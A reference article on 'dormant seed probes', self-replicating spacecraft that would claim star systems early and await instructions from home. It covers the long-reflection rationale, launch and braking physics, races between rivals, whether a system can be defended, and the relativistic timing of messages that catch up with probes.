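# Dormant seed probes: claiming star systems first and deciding what to do with them later

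## What a dormant seed probe is and what problem it is meant to solve

A dormant seed probe is an automated spacecraft that can build machinery from the material it finds at another star, but does not begin any large development there until its makers send instructions. It is called a seed because a small craft carries the means to grow into an industry. While dormant, it does not have to be switched off, and may repair itself, guard its surroundings and listen for messages, as long as it keeps to a short list of permitted tasks. Nobody has built such a probe, and very little has been written about the scheme itself. The clearest description is a few paragraphs in an online exchange with Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what their operators intend).

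Dormant seed probes would let a civilization claim star systems quickly and take much longer to decide how to use them. Otherwise, settling a system would decide who holds it and how it is used at the same time.

### The dilemma of when to launch

A civilization might be able to reach other stars before it has worked out what it wants from them. Humans have not worked this out yet. Aeon's *Cosmic expansion is a given. Who inherits the cosmos is not* asks what a programmer should tell a fleet of self-copying probes to do, and says that people have barely begun to imagine an answer.

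If such a civilization launches early, with probes free to develop whatever they reach, the probes carry the values of their launch date. The civilization may later reject those values, when it has little power to correct the results. A forum post, *Governments might prefer bringing resources back*, claims that no government in the solar system could keep long-term effective control of colonies beyond the closest handful of stars, though it calls the case for this powerful but not conclusive. *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI, adds that if an aggressor seized an occupied galaxy, its neighbours might need millions of years to hear of it and prepare a response. For reasons like these, *The Case Against The Stars* (2026), by the philosopher Caleb, counts sending out self-copying probes among the effectively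 irreversible acts, and argues that nobody should begin such acts until someone has demonstrated robust constraints against the suffering they might cause.

Launching late also has drawbacks. Where anyone may keep what they can grab and defend, those who wait get only what is left. Forethought describes how such a rule would push everyone to race, perhaps burning up much of a star's energy to drive more probes closer to light speed, and would favour "locust" value systems that want only to acquire and consume. Even without rivals, the expansion of the universe steadily carries distant galaxies out of reach. A long wait also may not be possible. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists the allocation of newly valuable resources beyond Earth among the challenges that a rapid advance in AI would force on institutions, and warns that by default there would be no time for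 extended deliberation.

### The life of a seed

Builders launch a seed from home, meaning the place where people deliberate and from which they will send instructions, usually the solar system. Before launch, the builders set the launch rules, which specify whom the seed obeys, what it may do while it waits for instructions, and what it does if none ever arrive. They do not have to decide before launch what the star system will be used for.

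The seed then flies at some fraction β of the speed of light while people at home keep debating what to do with the system. The deliberation time, T, is the number of years between the launch and the sending of instructions. On arrival, the seed slows down, finds raw material in asteroids or similar bodies, and builds only a power supply, a receiver, spare parts, and perhaps some defences. The launch rules must also determine whether the seed may copy itself and send the copies to other stars. This is a major choice because copying extends the claim but also multiplies the number of machines that must stay within their limits.

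The seed then listens for an instruction message, which travels from home at light speed. Its waiting time on site, W, is the number of years it spends at its target before the message arrives. Once the seed has received the message and verified that it is genuine, it begins development, following whatever plan was chosen at home. Any development beyond the permitted list before then is premature action, and in practice "dormant" mostly means that the seed is prevented from taking it.

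Suppose a seed flies at half light speed (β = 0.5) to a star 100 light-years away. (The figures in this example are the reference's own and ignore the time for speeding up and braking.) The seed arrives 200 years after launch. If deliberation lasts 120 years, home sends the instruction message in year 120 and it arrives in year 220, so the seed waits 20 years (W = 20). If home had held the probe until deliberation ended, it would have arrived in year 320.

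### Older ideas behind the scheme

The seed's ability to build comes from the idea of the von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that copies itself using local material. It is named after the mathematician John von Neumann, who produced the first mathematical theory of self-copying machines but did not propose the spacecraft. David Darling, in *von Neumann probe*, traces the idea to Michael Arbib, who discussed self-replicating automata in 1969 and again in a 1974 book chapter, and to Chris Boyce, who drew on that chapter for a 1979 book. Boyce imagined a craft with human-level intelligence that would reach a neighbouring star, mine its asteroids, build several copies of itself, including their engines, and send them to the next stars before it began exploring. Robert Freitas sketched a design in 1980 and estimated that there would be about a thousand years between generations of probes, given a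 tenfold improvement on the technology of the day. He and Francisco Valdes also compared self-copying probes with ordinary ones, and found that self-copying probes are better for searches of more than about a thousand stars, which extend beyond 100 light-years. Frank Tipler then used the idea to argue that humans are alone, because he estimated that such probes could colonize the whole galaxy in 300 million years and nobody has seen any here. Carl Sagan and William Newman, among others, disputed his conclusion.

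A von Neumann probe is a universal builder, so, as Darling points out, its creators can change its task from a distance, for example by transmitting plans for faster engines or better sensors. This ability matters more for seeds than self-copying does. Such messages would improve how a von Neumann probe does the work it already has, whereas a dormant seed would receive its main task by message.

The idea of a probe that waits has a different origin. In 1960 Ronald Bracewell, a radio astronomer at Stanford, published a short paper in *Nature* on how an advanced civilization might contact others. According to Centauri Dreams, a website on interstellar flight, he reasoned that with perhaps a thousand likely stars in range, nobody would run a thousand powerful transmitters for years in the hope that someone was listening. It made more sense to send a probe to each star. On arrival the probe would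 listen for radio signals from any inhabitants, then repeat them back, which would guarantee a wavelength the inhabitants already used. Unlike seed probes, Bracewell's probes did not copy themselves, and they waited for a sign of life at the target rather than for their own makers. The dormant Bracewell probe in Carl Sagan's novel *Contact* is a little closer to a seed. As Gizmodo's *Controlling the galaxy with von Neumann probes* notes, it lies near the star Vega and starts transmitting when a radio signal from Earth reaches it.

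The reason for holding back comes from moral philosophy. William MacAskill proposed a "long reflection", an idea Toby Ord restated in *The Precipice* (2020). Under this proposal, once humanity has brought the risk of its own destruction very low, it should take as few irreversible steps as it can while it works out what is valuable and what to do with its future. This would involve bargaining as well as philosophy, because people who still disagree at the end need terms for sharing space. Nobody can say in advance how long the reflection should take, so one suggestion is to continue for as long as people are still changing their minds, and to agree beforehand on a division of resources or a voting rule in case they never converge.

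Critics of the long reflection, including the economist Robin Hanson, worry about how it would be enforced. A ban on irreversible steps has to bind people who would gain by breaking it, and an authority strong enough to enforce the ban might never let the period end. Seeds look attractive because a group that had already sent them out would have less to lose by continuing to reflect. But launching self-replicating probes is a standard example of the irreversible steps that the long reflection is supposed to postpone, and launching a seed avoids being such a step only to the extent that the seed's restraint works.

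### The exchange with Christiano

Christiano had argued in an essay for decoupling deliberation from competition. He uses "deliberation" to cover thinking, learning and settling disagreements, and "competition" to cover making money, political manoeuvring and war. He feared that competition would increasingly shape what people come to want. Pausing competition until everyone had finished thinking would be a lot to ask of rivals. He proposed instead that competition continue, with trustworthy AI systems acting for each party. Meanwhile, the parties would deliberate in safety, and later they would direct the resources their systems had won.

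A commenter asked how this would work in space. Efficient competitors would presumably launch as fast as possible, and some of their ships would end up permanently unable to communicate with each other. The commenter suggested that the competitors could pause before colonizing, finish deliberating first, send copies or models of the deliberators along, or send ships ahead and instruct them later. In the last case, the ships might obey only orders with the right cryptographic signature, which their owners would release once the bargaining on Earth was done. The commenter was unsure whether the other bargainers could check how a ship would respond to any given message. All these options also assumed that defence is much stronger than attack in space.

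Christiano thought it fairly likely that ships would travel slowly enough for those at home to deliberate and then beam instructions to the ships. He thought it pretty unlikely that anyone would need this scheme, but said it would probably be reasonably painless if everything else failed.

The doubt rests on Christiano's forecast that, at technological maturity, minds might run something like a million times faster than flesh-and-blood humans, while colonization would still take decades to millennia. Such minds could reach clear agreements about space long before the ships mattered. The commenter replied that deliberation centred on biological humans would be far slower, slow enough that launching first might make sense. Christiano agreed that it would be slow, and that ships fast enough to matter could leave around the time technology accelerated sharply rather than decades afterwards. He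 had been imagining ten years or more for human deliberation, perhaps a generation, and conceded that even this might be unrealistic. His tentative best guess was that quick agreements would come first and protect the slower deliberators from falling behind, and that people would then decide at their own pace what to do with their shares.

His verdict is therefore conditional, and he said he had not thought much about the details. The fallback becomes a realistic option if the quick agreements fail, or if people distrust fast artificial deliberation and insist on doing the thinking themselves. It would still be open to his main objection, that whoever compromised home would also gain some control over everything that takes orders from home.

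A related proposal from August 2026 also depends on messages from home. Forethought, developing a suggestion from the space governance supplement to a scenario called *AI 2040*, would put a superintelligent "nightwatchman" on every departing probe. It would enforce a narrow code, chiefly respect for property and bans on destroying the universe or creating suffering on an astronomical scale, and it would accept policy changes from legitimate authorities after departure. Unlike a seed, the colony it guards could develop from the first day. Even though the policies could be updated remotely, Forethought calls the arrangement a lock-in event, meaning that some rule could become impossible or prohibitively difficult to change, and accepts that launches might have to wait until people have reflected on the code.

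### Three aims

People who find the scheme appealing may want different things from it. A seed that reaches its star before any rival but never receives a message from home only keeps rivals out, which may be enough for some of them but not for others.

One aim is to save time. The probe travels while people at home are still arguing about what to do with the star system, so development starts sooner than it would if the probe left after the argument was over. In the worked case above, the gain is 100 years. Andrew Kao has suggested something similar for crewed travel, where spacefarers face thousands of years or more in transit and might as well hold the long reflection on the way. By Christiano's rough estimate, however, each year of delay loses only about a billionth of the total value, so a century loses about one ten-millionth (the multiplication is this reference's own). Anyone who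 accepts a figure of that order has almost no reason to launch seeds merely to save time.

Arriving before rivals can matter far more, because a latecomer may lose the whole system and not just a century's use of it. Christiano's figure measures the combined loss to everyone, so it is little guide to what one party loses when another arrives first. He guessed that claiming nearby stars under a first-come rule would be the main early reason for speed, though he expected people to abandon such a rule before they colonized anything. This reason would disappear if they did, or if attack proved as strong as defence in space, since the first to arrive could not then count on keeping what they held. Christiano thought that such a balance between attack and defence was perhaps the most likely single reason for deciding everything in advance.

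Dormant seeds are also meant to keep choices open, and whether they do depends on the alternative. A seed preserves many more options than a probe that starts developing its system on arrival. But it gives up some options compared with not launching, because it puts a machine at the star that runs on rules written before the civilization had decided what to do there. A civilization with no rivals and no hurry would therefore keep more options open by not launching any probes.

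## Arriving first and holding a star system without developing it

The strongest reason to send seeds early is that rivals might claim the stars first. To prevent this, a seed has to reach its star before anyone else and then hold it while building almost nothing. Researchers have written a fair amount about arriving first but much less about holding, and nearly all of them assume that whoever arrives starts building at once.

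### What a launch takes

The most detailed published design is in Armstrong and Sandberg's *Eternity in six hours* (2013). They found that six hours of the Sun's output would power the launch of self-copying probes to every galaxy a civilization could ever reach. Most of their figures for a single probe also apply to a seed bound for a nearby star.

"Eternity in Six Hours" separates the replicator, which copies itself on arrival, from the probe, which is the replicator plus its rockets. The paper takes as its guide an acorn, which weighs about a gram and grows into a large solar-powered structure that makes more acorns. It assumes a replicator of 30 grams, including its AI and manipulator arms. Its upper limit is the 500 tons of Freitas's 1980 design, about 17 million times as much. Memory is not an obstacle, since a gram of diamond with two kinds of carbon atom serving as bits could hold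 about twenty times the paper's estimate of all human data. However, the 30-gram figure comes from an analogy with living things, not an engineering result.

Most of a probe's mass is there for braking. A coilgun (a long row of electromagnetic coils that push the craft without touching it) stays at home and does all the work of speeding up. The craft has to carry what it needs to slow down, and the rocket equation makes that need exponential:

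starting mass = replicator mass × e^(artanh(β) / u)

Here β is the speed the craft must lose and u is the engine's effective exhaust speed, both as fractions of the speed of light, and artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent. For u, Armstrong and Sandberg take about 0.04 for nuclear fission, 0.084 for fusion and 0.57 for antimatter. A 30-gram replicator then needs a 35-ton fission craft to stop from half light speed, a 15-ton fusion craft to stop from 80 per cent, or a 5-kilogram antimatter craft to stop from 99 per cent. In *Anders Sandberg on Space Colonization*, an interview with Muehlhauser, Sandberg said critics should attack these efficiencies and the payload size, because halving the exhaust speed squares the ratio of starting mass to payload.

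Launching the 35-ton craft takes about 10²¹ joules if the launcher wastes half its power. Humanity uses that much energy in roughly a year and a half, and the Sun emits it in under three millionths of a second. With a 500-ton replicator, the craft would grow to almost 600 million tons and its launch would take 43 seconds of the Sun's entire output, which no civilization confined to one planet could pay for. Going slower saves an enormous amount. To stop from a tenth of light speed, a fission craft needs only about 12.5 times the mass of its payload, so the 500-ton replicator could leave in a craft of some 6,300 tons, for about six times the launch energy of the 30-gram one at half light speed. (The calculations in this paragraph are the reference's own, worked from the masses and efficiencies that Armstrong and Sandberg give.)

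A probe might also brake without fuel. Dana Andrews and Robert Zubrin proposed a magnetic sail, a superconducting loop whose field pushes against the thin gas between the stars. Sandberg told Muehlhauser that, according to their results, the sail could slow a probe from 99 per cent of light speed to ordinary planetary speeds in about two centuries. The probe would travel a few hundred light-years while slowing, which is too far for a very fast seed aimed at a star 100 light-years away.

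Dust destroys some of the probes on the way. For one probe to survive on average, a sender must launch e^(d/s), where d is the distance to the target and s is a safe distance that depends on the probe's width and the density of dangerous grains. Dust between galaxies is so thin that Armstrong and Sandberg allow 40 probes per target at 99 per cent of light speed and two at the lower speeds. Inside a galaxy the density can be a few million times higher, and Sandberg put the safe distance there at about a thousand parsecs, or 3,300 light-years, for an unshielded probe. With that safe distance, a sender would lose about 3 per cent of probes on a journey of 100 light-years, but would need some 20 probes per target at 3,000 parsecs and 22,000 at 10,000 parsecs (this report's own arithmetic). Nobody has measured how common the larger, more dangerous grains are. Shielding would help. Flying more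 slowly would also help, but mainly at speeds below a tenth of light speed.

On arrival, the replicator lands on an asteroid, spreads solar collectors and starts turning rock into machinery. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate how fast this can go by modelling the dismantling of Mercury. In the model, the machines start with one square kilometre of solar panels and use a tenth of their energy to lift material off the planet. Each load takes five years to become working collectors in orbit, which beam power back to speed up the digging. Mercury is gone after 31 years, with most of the mass leaving in the last four. The swarm of collectors can then power launches to other stars, so that two or three generations of probes reach nearly every star in a galaxy. A dormant seed would have to stop near the very start of this process.

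### Racing to a star

What happens when two groups set out for the same stars is the subject of Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*. Each group has a stock of matter, makes a fraction f of it into probes, and converts the rest perfectly into launch energy. Setting the energy available equal to the energy needed gives the probes' speed:

v = c√(1 − f²)

If both groups start from the same place at the same time, the one with more resources wins, because it can send identical probes to identical targets and have energy left over to make them faster. Suppose a poorer group puts half its stock into probes, which gives them 87 per cent of light speed. A group with twice the stock could launch the same mass of probes at 97 per cent, and would reach a star 100 light-years away about 12 years sooner. (The example is the reference's own and leaves out braking.)

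The poorer group could send fewer, faster probes to a handful of good targets. If the richer group sees this, it can do the same and still win, so the poorer group is the more tempted to launch early and in secret. Dust and radiation also limit how fast a probe can go. Once both groups reach that limit, extra money buys only extra probes, which Sandberg compares to lottery tickets. The richer group may not be the one with the bigger economy today. A commenter on the forum post *3 stages of competition for the long term future* points out that a country far behind the leading power could overtake it by being the first to build solar collectors in space on a large scale.

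A head start is worth less than it seems, because a later, faster probe may pass the first one. If a probe leaves for a star at distance L with speed v₁, and another leaves d years later with a higher speed v₂, the later one arrives first when

L(1/v₁ − 1/v₂) > d

The seed in the earlier example flies at half light speed to a star 100 light-years away and arrives in year 200. Against a rival at 80 per cent of light speed, the left-hand side is 100 × (2 − 1.25) = 75 years. A rival that leaves in year 60 therefore arrives first, in year 185, while one that leaves in year 80 arrives in year 205, five years too late. Nothing that leaves after year 100 can overtake the seed, because even light would arrive later. The heavy seed at a tenth of light speed is much easier to overtake, since a craft at half light speed could leave almost 800 years later and still beat it. The condition is Sandberg's,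 and the figures are the reference's own. A civilization should also apply the condition to its own plans and delay a launch if it expects a large enough improvement in speed soon. Sandberg concludes that rational competitors might all wait until their technology stops improving, except that the richest would then win, which gives the others a reason to launch early.

Sandberg's most awkward result for dormant seeds concerns groups that stop to collect resources on the way. In his example, one group has 80 per cent of a solar system's resources and sends a probe straight to a target 200 light-years away, where it arrives after 240 years. The weaker group, limited to 55 per cent of light speed, would need about 360 years to go directly. But if it first spreads to nearby stars, gathers energy there for between 7 and 40 years, and pools it for one fast trip, it can arrive after 214 years. Sandberg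 calls the stronger group's plan a major strategic mistake, since it could have seized the same nearby stars itself. A group that sends dormant seeds to its neighbouring stars comes close to making this mistake, because it denies those stars to others but gets no fuel from them. It may then lose the more distant stars to a rival that does burn fuel. A civilization in such a race would probably have to decide before launch how to use a few nearby systems, instead of leaving them dormant.

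The pressure could grow worse over many generations of probes. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) models colonists who spread from one "oasis" to the next. The first to land takes everything, because nobody can enforce property rights ahead of a frontier that moves at near light speed. If the colonists want different things and act independently for long enough, the fastest to spread will end up at the leading edge. Colonists there put all of an oasis's growth into launching seeds, and on average one seed from each oasis survives to settle another. Seeds that wait for instructions before copying themselves would soon fall behind such a frontier. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan leaves selection little time to work, because most targets receive probes directly from home and the process ends after two or three generations. Hanson (2008) later restated the argument so that the outcome depends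 on how strongly our descendants coordinate, and an agreement made before the first launches would be one form of coordination.

Arriving first might matter for control as well as for resources. In *Outrunning the law*, Armstrong, Sandberg and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2015) considered groups in space that want to escape or rule one another. They found that a competing group would likely either flee at a sizeable fraction of light speed or expand in every direction and claim as much as possible. A group could also expand to leave others nowhere to flee. Dormant seeds would do this with few resources, so other groups might see a launch as an attempt to confine them, even if the senders said they were keeping their options open.

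### What a seed may build while it waits

"Dormant" can describe anything from inert cargo to a guarded base, so the launch rules have to limit what a seed may do. The table lists six steps, each including the ones above it. The entries and their order are original to this report, since no published source gives such a list.

| Step | What it secures | What it uses up |
|---|---|---|
| Presence only | Proof of having arrived first, for rivals who care about that | Nothing in the system, but the craft wears out |
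| Self-repair | Survival through a long wait | A little asteroid material and a small power supply |
| A receiver | The ability to take instructions from home | Metal for a large antenna or telescope, and more power |
| Defences | Warning of other craft, and a chance to deflect or destroy them | Asteroid material, bursts of high power, and some of the neighbours' trust |
| Energy collectors | Power for defence, and a head start if the seed has to grow quickly | More asteroid material, and starlight that would otherwise escape |
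| Dismantling of planets | Nearly all of the star's output, and the means to launch to other stars | The planets, anything living on them, and the choice of keeping them |

Only the last step, taking Mercury apart, is hard to undo. Overcoming the planet's gravity requires at least 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, and putting it back together would be difficult. The earlier steps use so little material that a civilization would hardly miss it. Even energy collectors need not use up a planet. Armstrong and Sandberg expect them to consist mostly of metal film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick. By this report's own estimates, enough film to enclose the Sun at Mercury's distance would have about a thousandth of Mercury's mass, excluding struts and generators, and enough to catch one per cent of the light would have a hundredth of that.

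A seed with a few collectors and the skill to build more is physically close to being able to take planets apart, though, so its rules are almost all that holds it back. Growing from one square kilometre of panels to a complete shell means multiplying the area by about 4 × 10¹⁶, which takes 55 doublings. If that takes 31 years, the average doubling time is just under seven months (again the reference's own calculation).

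### Whether a dormant seed can hold a system

A seed would give its senders no legal title to a star system. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars nations from appropriating outer space or celestial bodies by any means, including claims of sovereignty, use, or occupation. It also makes states responsible for what their companies and citizens do in space, although lawyers disagree about how far the ban on appropriation binds private owners. Unless states replace the treaty, "claiming" a star system can only mean physically occupying it or relying on an understanding that rivals choose to respect.

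Sandberg assumes that nobody can take a system once someone else has it. He reasons that a civilization able to convert matter into energy could threaten to dissipate the system's resources before an invader could use them. The invader would then have used its own resources on the attack and gained nothing. Sandberg notes that this threat does not deter an invader who wants something other than the resources.

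A dormant seed could not carry out this threat. One square kilometre of panels at Mercury's distance from the Sun would give it about 3 billion watts, and at that rate it would need some 19 trillion years to supply the energy to pull apart a single planet like Mercury (the reference's own figures). It would first have to build up a large industry, which would end its dormancy. The senders would also have to want the threat carried out, and to instruct the seed in its launch rules to destroy what they had sent it to preserve.

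Even without scorched-earth tactics, defenders in space have several advantages. An attacker has to spend energy to cross the distance, whereas the defender is already there. Anything slower than light gives some warning, and an invader that wants to stop has to brake, which means pointing a bright exhaust at the defender. The defender can make an incoming projectile miss with a small sideways push, without vaporizing it. Long-range beams give no warning, but they hit only what is still where the attacker last saw it, so a defender who keeps moving is hard to harm. These advantages grow with distance. They look large between galaxies but are much smaller between neighbouring stars, where most seeds would go first.

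Critics disagree about the physics as well as the strategy. The unsigned review *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?* finds an error of ten orders of magnitude in one such argument's treatment of beam spread, though it grants that the main conclusion may survive. The correction probably matters less for seeds, because distances between stars are so much shorter. By this reference's estimate, a mirror about 3,000 kilometres wide could focus near-infrared light on a spot 300 kilometres across at 100 light-years. Branwen (2009), in *Colder wars*, takes the opposite view overall, arguing that every system is open to surprise attack from many directions, that nobody can fortify space or fall back and regroup, and that the victim may not know whom to strike in return. Identifying the attacker would be especially hard for seeds, since home would learn of an attack only years or centuries later,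 from whatever signal got out.

Local defences may not stop some other dangers at all. The forum post *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* lists self-replicating machines, strange matter (a hypothetical form of matter that might convert ordinary matter on contact) and vacuum decay (a collapse of the present state of space). A commenter on the post replied that a civilization with even one swarm of collectors around a star is virtually invulnerable unless physicists are badly wrong about something, but a dormant seed has no such swarm. Sandberg told Muehlhauser that whether an occupied galaxy could keep out replicating probes still needed research, and that much of long-term strategy might depend on the answer.

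The case for defence also depends on the defender having factories, widely spread sensors and spare power. A seed has almost none of these and sits beside a star whose position anyone can predict. However, it is small and could hide copies of itself among thousands of asteroids. Hiding would let the seed survive, but a rival could still land on a neighbouring asteroid and develop the system.

If the rival is another newly landed seed, the two begin as near equals, and the result depends on who starts growing first. At the average rate in the Mercury model, a dormant seed that reacts five years after its rival has begun to build would find itself outmatched more than 400 to one. Suppose instead that it had already put up 1,000 square kilometres of collectors during its wait. It would then be ten doublings ahead of a newcomer with one, which is worth between five and six years of delay. Warning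 time matters too. If the seed can see a rival's launch from 100 light-years away, it has 100 years before a craft at half light speed arrives, 25 years at 80 per cent of light speed, and one year at 99 per cent. Only the first of these is long enough to complete the 31-year programme. (All the figures in this paragraph are the reference's own, and they treat growth as smooth, which it would not be in the first few years.)

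A seed with a modest base could plausibly hold a system against similar probes that arrive later, but only if its rules let it respond without permission from home. Those rules could also lead it to start developing the system too soon. Against a neighbour that has already developed a whole star, the seed would have to rely on the neighbour's restraint.

*Relativistic Colonization*, another forum post, raises a different worry. It argues that the seed might hold very little because inert probes lose to active ones. Armstrong and Sandberg's probes stay inert in flight and begin to copy themselves only after landing. A rival might gather matter and copy itself in flight, so that a broad swarm reached every part of a galaxy at about the same time. If the inert probe leaves first and the swarm follows at the same speed 10,000 years later, the probe's descendants can cover a radius of at most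 10,000 light-years before the swarm arrives. (The post says 20,000, apparently by mistake, but the conclusion still holds.) In a galaxy 100,000 light-years across, the swarm takes most of the stars.

Commenters replied that to use matter along its path, a probe must either bring that matter up to its own speed or stop to collect it, and that both take a great deal of energy. The post's author agreed but expected that stops could be rare enough to keep the average speed above 90 per cent of light speed. Nobody has worked out a design, so the active probe remains more speculative than the inert one. The argument matters little for a single star, because one arrival is enough. It matters more for a seed sent to another galaxy, because a seed that may not copy itself holds only one star among hundreds of billions, and an active rival can take the rest.

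### A published model of securing first and waiting

The closest published idea to the dormant seed is the aestivation hypothesis, a proposed explanation for why nobody has seen any aliens. It is named after the way some animals sleep through a hot season. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) suggests that old civilizations may have spread widely, secured the resources they wanted and gone quiet until the universe grows colder, when computing will take less energy. Erasing one bit of information takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of the surroundings that absorb the waste heat. Those surroundings are now at about 3 K, and in about 1.4 trillion years they will approach a minimum near 10⁻³⁰ K. A joule saved until then would allow about 10³⁰ times as many erasures as it would now.

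Like dormant seeds, the hypothesis requires a civilization to gain control of a large volume, coordinate well enough that nobody spends the resources early, and keep rivals out. Sandberg and colleagues accept that their idea fails if nobody can protect a colonized volume from invasion. They also come close to the reasoning behind seeds when they discuss uncertainty about values. A civilization that has to fix its colonization plan early, and cannot renegotiate it later, may want to keep the option of acting on other theories of value. They would build that flexibility into the plan from the start, whereas in the seed scheme home sends the missing part of the plan later.

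There are also large differences. An aestivating civilization knows what it wants and waits for better conditions, and its wait would be about a hundred million times longer than a 10,000-year deliberation. It would not leave its stars alone either. The aestivation hypothesis predicts that observers should see civilizations strongly damping processes that waste resources, which would require a great deal of work before the sleep began.

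Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reject the reason for waiting, which assumes that a computer has to dump its waste entropy (roughly, disorder) into the cosmic background. Today's universe is full of matter that is out of balance and can absorb more entropy. If two bodies are at different temperatures, for example, an engine that runs on the heat flowing between them can power the erasure of bits and put the entropy into the cooler body until the temperatures are equal. The number of bits it can erase depends on how far from balance the bodies were at the start, and a colder sky does not raise it. A civilization would gain by waiting for the cold only after it had taken control of all the matter it could reach and used up all the imbalances within it. Bennett and colleagues add that the cooling of the background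 is an extra reason to take control of as much matter as possible, including matter that is already inert. They call their model crude and doubt that a more realistic one would show any reward for waiting.

If they are right, the case for taking control early still stands, but a seed gains nothing by waiting for the universe to cool. Staying dormant is then worthwhile only if it leads to better decisions at home, and the benefit of those decisions must outweigh the energy lost as the star keeps shining.

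### What an idle star loses

The Sun emits 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. Over 10,000 years, which is about 3.16 × 10¹¹ seconds, an untouched star like it radiates

3.8 × 10²⁶ W × 3.16 × 10¹¹ s ≈ 1.2 × 10³⁸ joules

Dividing by the square of the speed of light turns this into a mass of 1.3 × 10²¹ kilograms, or about 2 per cent of the Moon. The star loses less than a billionth of its own mass. Measured against the light it will give off in a lifetime of some ten billion years, the loss is about one part in a million. The planets and asteroids stay almost as they were. (These calculations, and the comparison below, are the reference's own, and they ignore the thin wind of particles that a star also sheds.)

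Energy collectors would not slow the star's loss of fuel. They catch light that has already left the star, and the seed would have to use or store that light. Saving the fuel would require lifting hydrogen off the star and keeping it cold, which is a larger project than dismantling the planets.

Losing a millionth of a star's light matters little to an owner who expects to keep the star for billions of years. It matters far more in a race, because that light amounts to about a billion times the kinetic energy needed in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan to send a pair of probes at half the speed of light to every galaxy within range. A group still competing for other stars therefore gives up much more by staying dormant than one whose claims everyone already accepts.

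## When a later message catches up with a probe

How long a seed has to stay dormant depends on when its instructions reach it. Simple algebra gives that time from the deliberation time T, the probe speed β and the distance to the target. It also gives the time a civilization saves by launching before deciding what to do.

Messerschmitt, Morrison and colleagues (2023), in *Timing relationships and resulting communications challenges in relativistic travel*, worked out when signals from home reach a fast spacecraft and when its replies return. They mostly had crewed ships in mind, with engines that fire for the whole journey. A seed that leaves from a coilgun coasts nearly all the way, which makes the sums simpler. (Except where a source is named, the derivations and figures below are the reference's own and use standard special relativity.)

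### The catch-up point

We measure time in years and distance in light-years, so light travels one light-year per year. We assume that the probe reaches full speed instantly, holds that speed, and stops instantly at the target. We also assume that home and target stay the same distance apart and that space does not expand. Sandberg notes that expansion has negligible effects within clusters of galaxies, so the last assumption is safe for every star in the Milky Way and for the Andromeda galaxy.

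The journey can be drawn on a graph, with distance from home running to the right and time running upwards. Home stays put, so it is a vertical line along the left edge. The target is another vertical line further right. Light travels along lines at 45 degrees. The probe starts in the bottom left corner and follows a steeper line, because it needs more than a year to cover each light-year. At half light speed, its line rises two years for every light-year it moves right.

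The message's line starts T years up the left edge and rises to the right at 45 degrees. It is shallower than the probe's line, so the two must cross if the probe keeps going. If they cross before the target's line, the message reaches the probe in flight. Otherwise the probe reaches the target first, where its line turns vertical, and the message meets it further up the page.

To find the crossing, note that after t years the probe is βt light-years from home. The message leaves in year T, so by year t it has covered t − T light-years. The two are level when

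t − T = βt

Moving the terms in t to one side gives t(1 − β) = T, so the message overtakes the probe in year

t = T/(1 − β)

and the distance from home at that moment is β times as large:

x = βT/(1 − β)

A message sent T years after a probe travelling at a fraction β of light speed starts βT light-years behind it and closes the gap by 1 − β light-years each year. The gap shrinks by half a light-year per year if the probe travels at half light speed, but by only a hundredth of a light-year per year if it travels at 99 per cent. For the same T, the time from the probe's launch until the message catches up is therefore 50 times as long for the faster probe.

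| Deliberation time T (years) | Probe speed β | Year of catch-up | Distance from home (light-years) | Probe's own clock (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,732 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 100,000 | 99,000 | 14,107 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.5 | 2,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,732,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.99 | 100,000,000 | 99,000,000 | 14,107,000 |

These figures are for a probe that never stops. The last one lies far outside our group of galaxies, where the expansion of the universe starts to matter and the formula is only approximate.

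The effect is tiny for anything people have launched so far. Voyager 1 travels at 61,155 kilometres an hour, according to Space.com's *1 light-day from Earth! NASA's Voyager 1 probe hits huge milestone*. A signal that leaves Earth when the craft is one light-day away, or about 26 billion kilometres, takes 24 hours and about five seconds to reach it. The extra five seconds are the time light needs to cover the roughly 1.5 million kilometres Voyager travels in the meantime.

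### What the probe's own clock reads

The last column of the table allows for the slowing of moving clocks. Judged from home, a clock on the probe runs slow by a factor of √(1 − β²), so when the message arrives it reads

T/(1 − β) × √(1 − β²)

Since 1 − β² equals (1 − β)(1 + β), this simplifies to

T × √((1 + β)/(1 − β))

The square root is the relativistic Doppler factor, which is about 1.73 at half light speed and 14.1 at 99 per cent. Everything sent from home to a receding probe is stretched by this factor, including the signal's wavelength and the length of any broadcast. A probe travelling at 99 per cent of light speed would see a live transmission of the debate at home at one-fourteenth of normal speed. In an example from Messerschmitt and colleagues, a ship that has accelerated at Earth gravity for two years by its own clock takes 7.87 hours to receive one hour of a football match.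 Once a seed has stopped at its target, the stretching ends and its clock runs at the same rate as clocks at home.

A reply from a probe in flight takes as long to get home as the message took to reach the probe. If the message is sent T years after launch and the probe travels at a fraction β of light speed, the reply arrives in year T(1 + β)/(1 − β), which is T times the square of the Doppler factor. For instructions sent in year 1,000, the reply arrives in year 3,000 from a probe at half light speed and in year 199,000 from one at 99 per cent. A civilization might therefore wait far longer to learn whether its fast probes had received their instructions than it took to agree on them.

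### How long a seed waits at its target

Most seeds sent to nearby stars will have stopped before the message comes. If the target is D light-years away, the seed arrives in year D/β and the message in year T + D. The waiting time on site is the difference:

W = T + D − D/β = T − D(1/β − 1)

The term D(1/β − 1) is the probe's lag behind light, or how many years after light it would reach the target if both left home together. At half light speed, the lag in years equals the distance in light-years. At a tenth of light speed, it is nine times that number, and at 99 per cent of light speed, about one-hundredth.

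If the lag is longer than T, W is negative and the message reaches the seed in flight. This happens exactly when the target lies beyond the catch-up point. The condition is the same as Sandberg's for a fast probe overtaking a slow one, with a beam of light in place of the fast probe. If the seed cannot pick up signals in flight, home can repeat the message until the seed lands. The copy that arrives as the seed lands leaves home after launch by a time equal to the lag.

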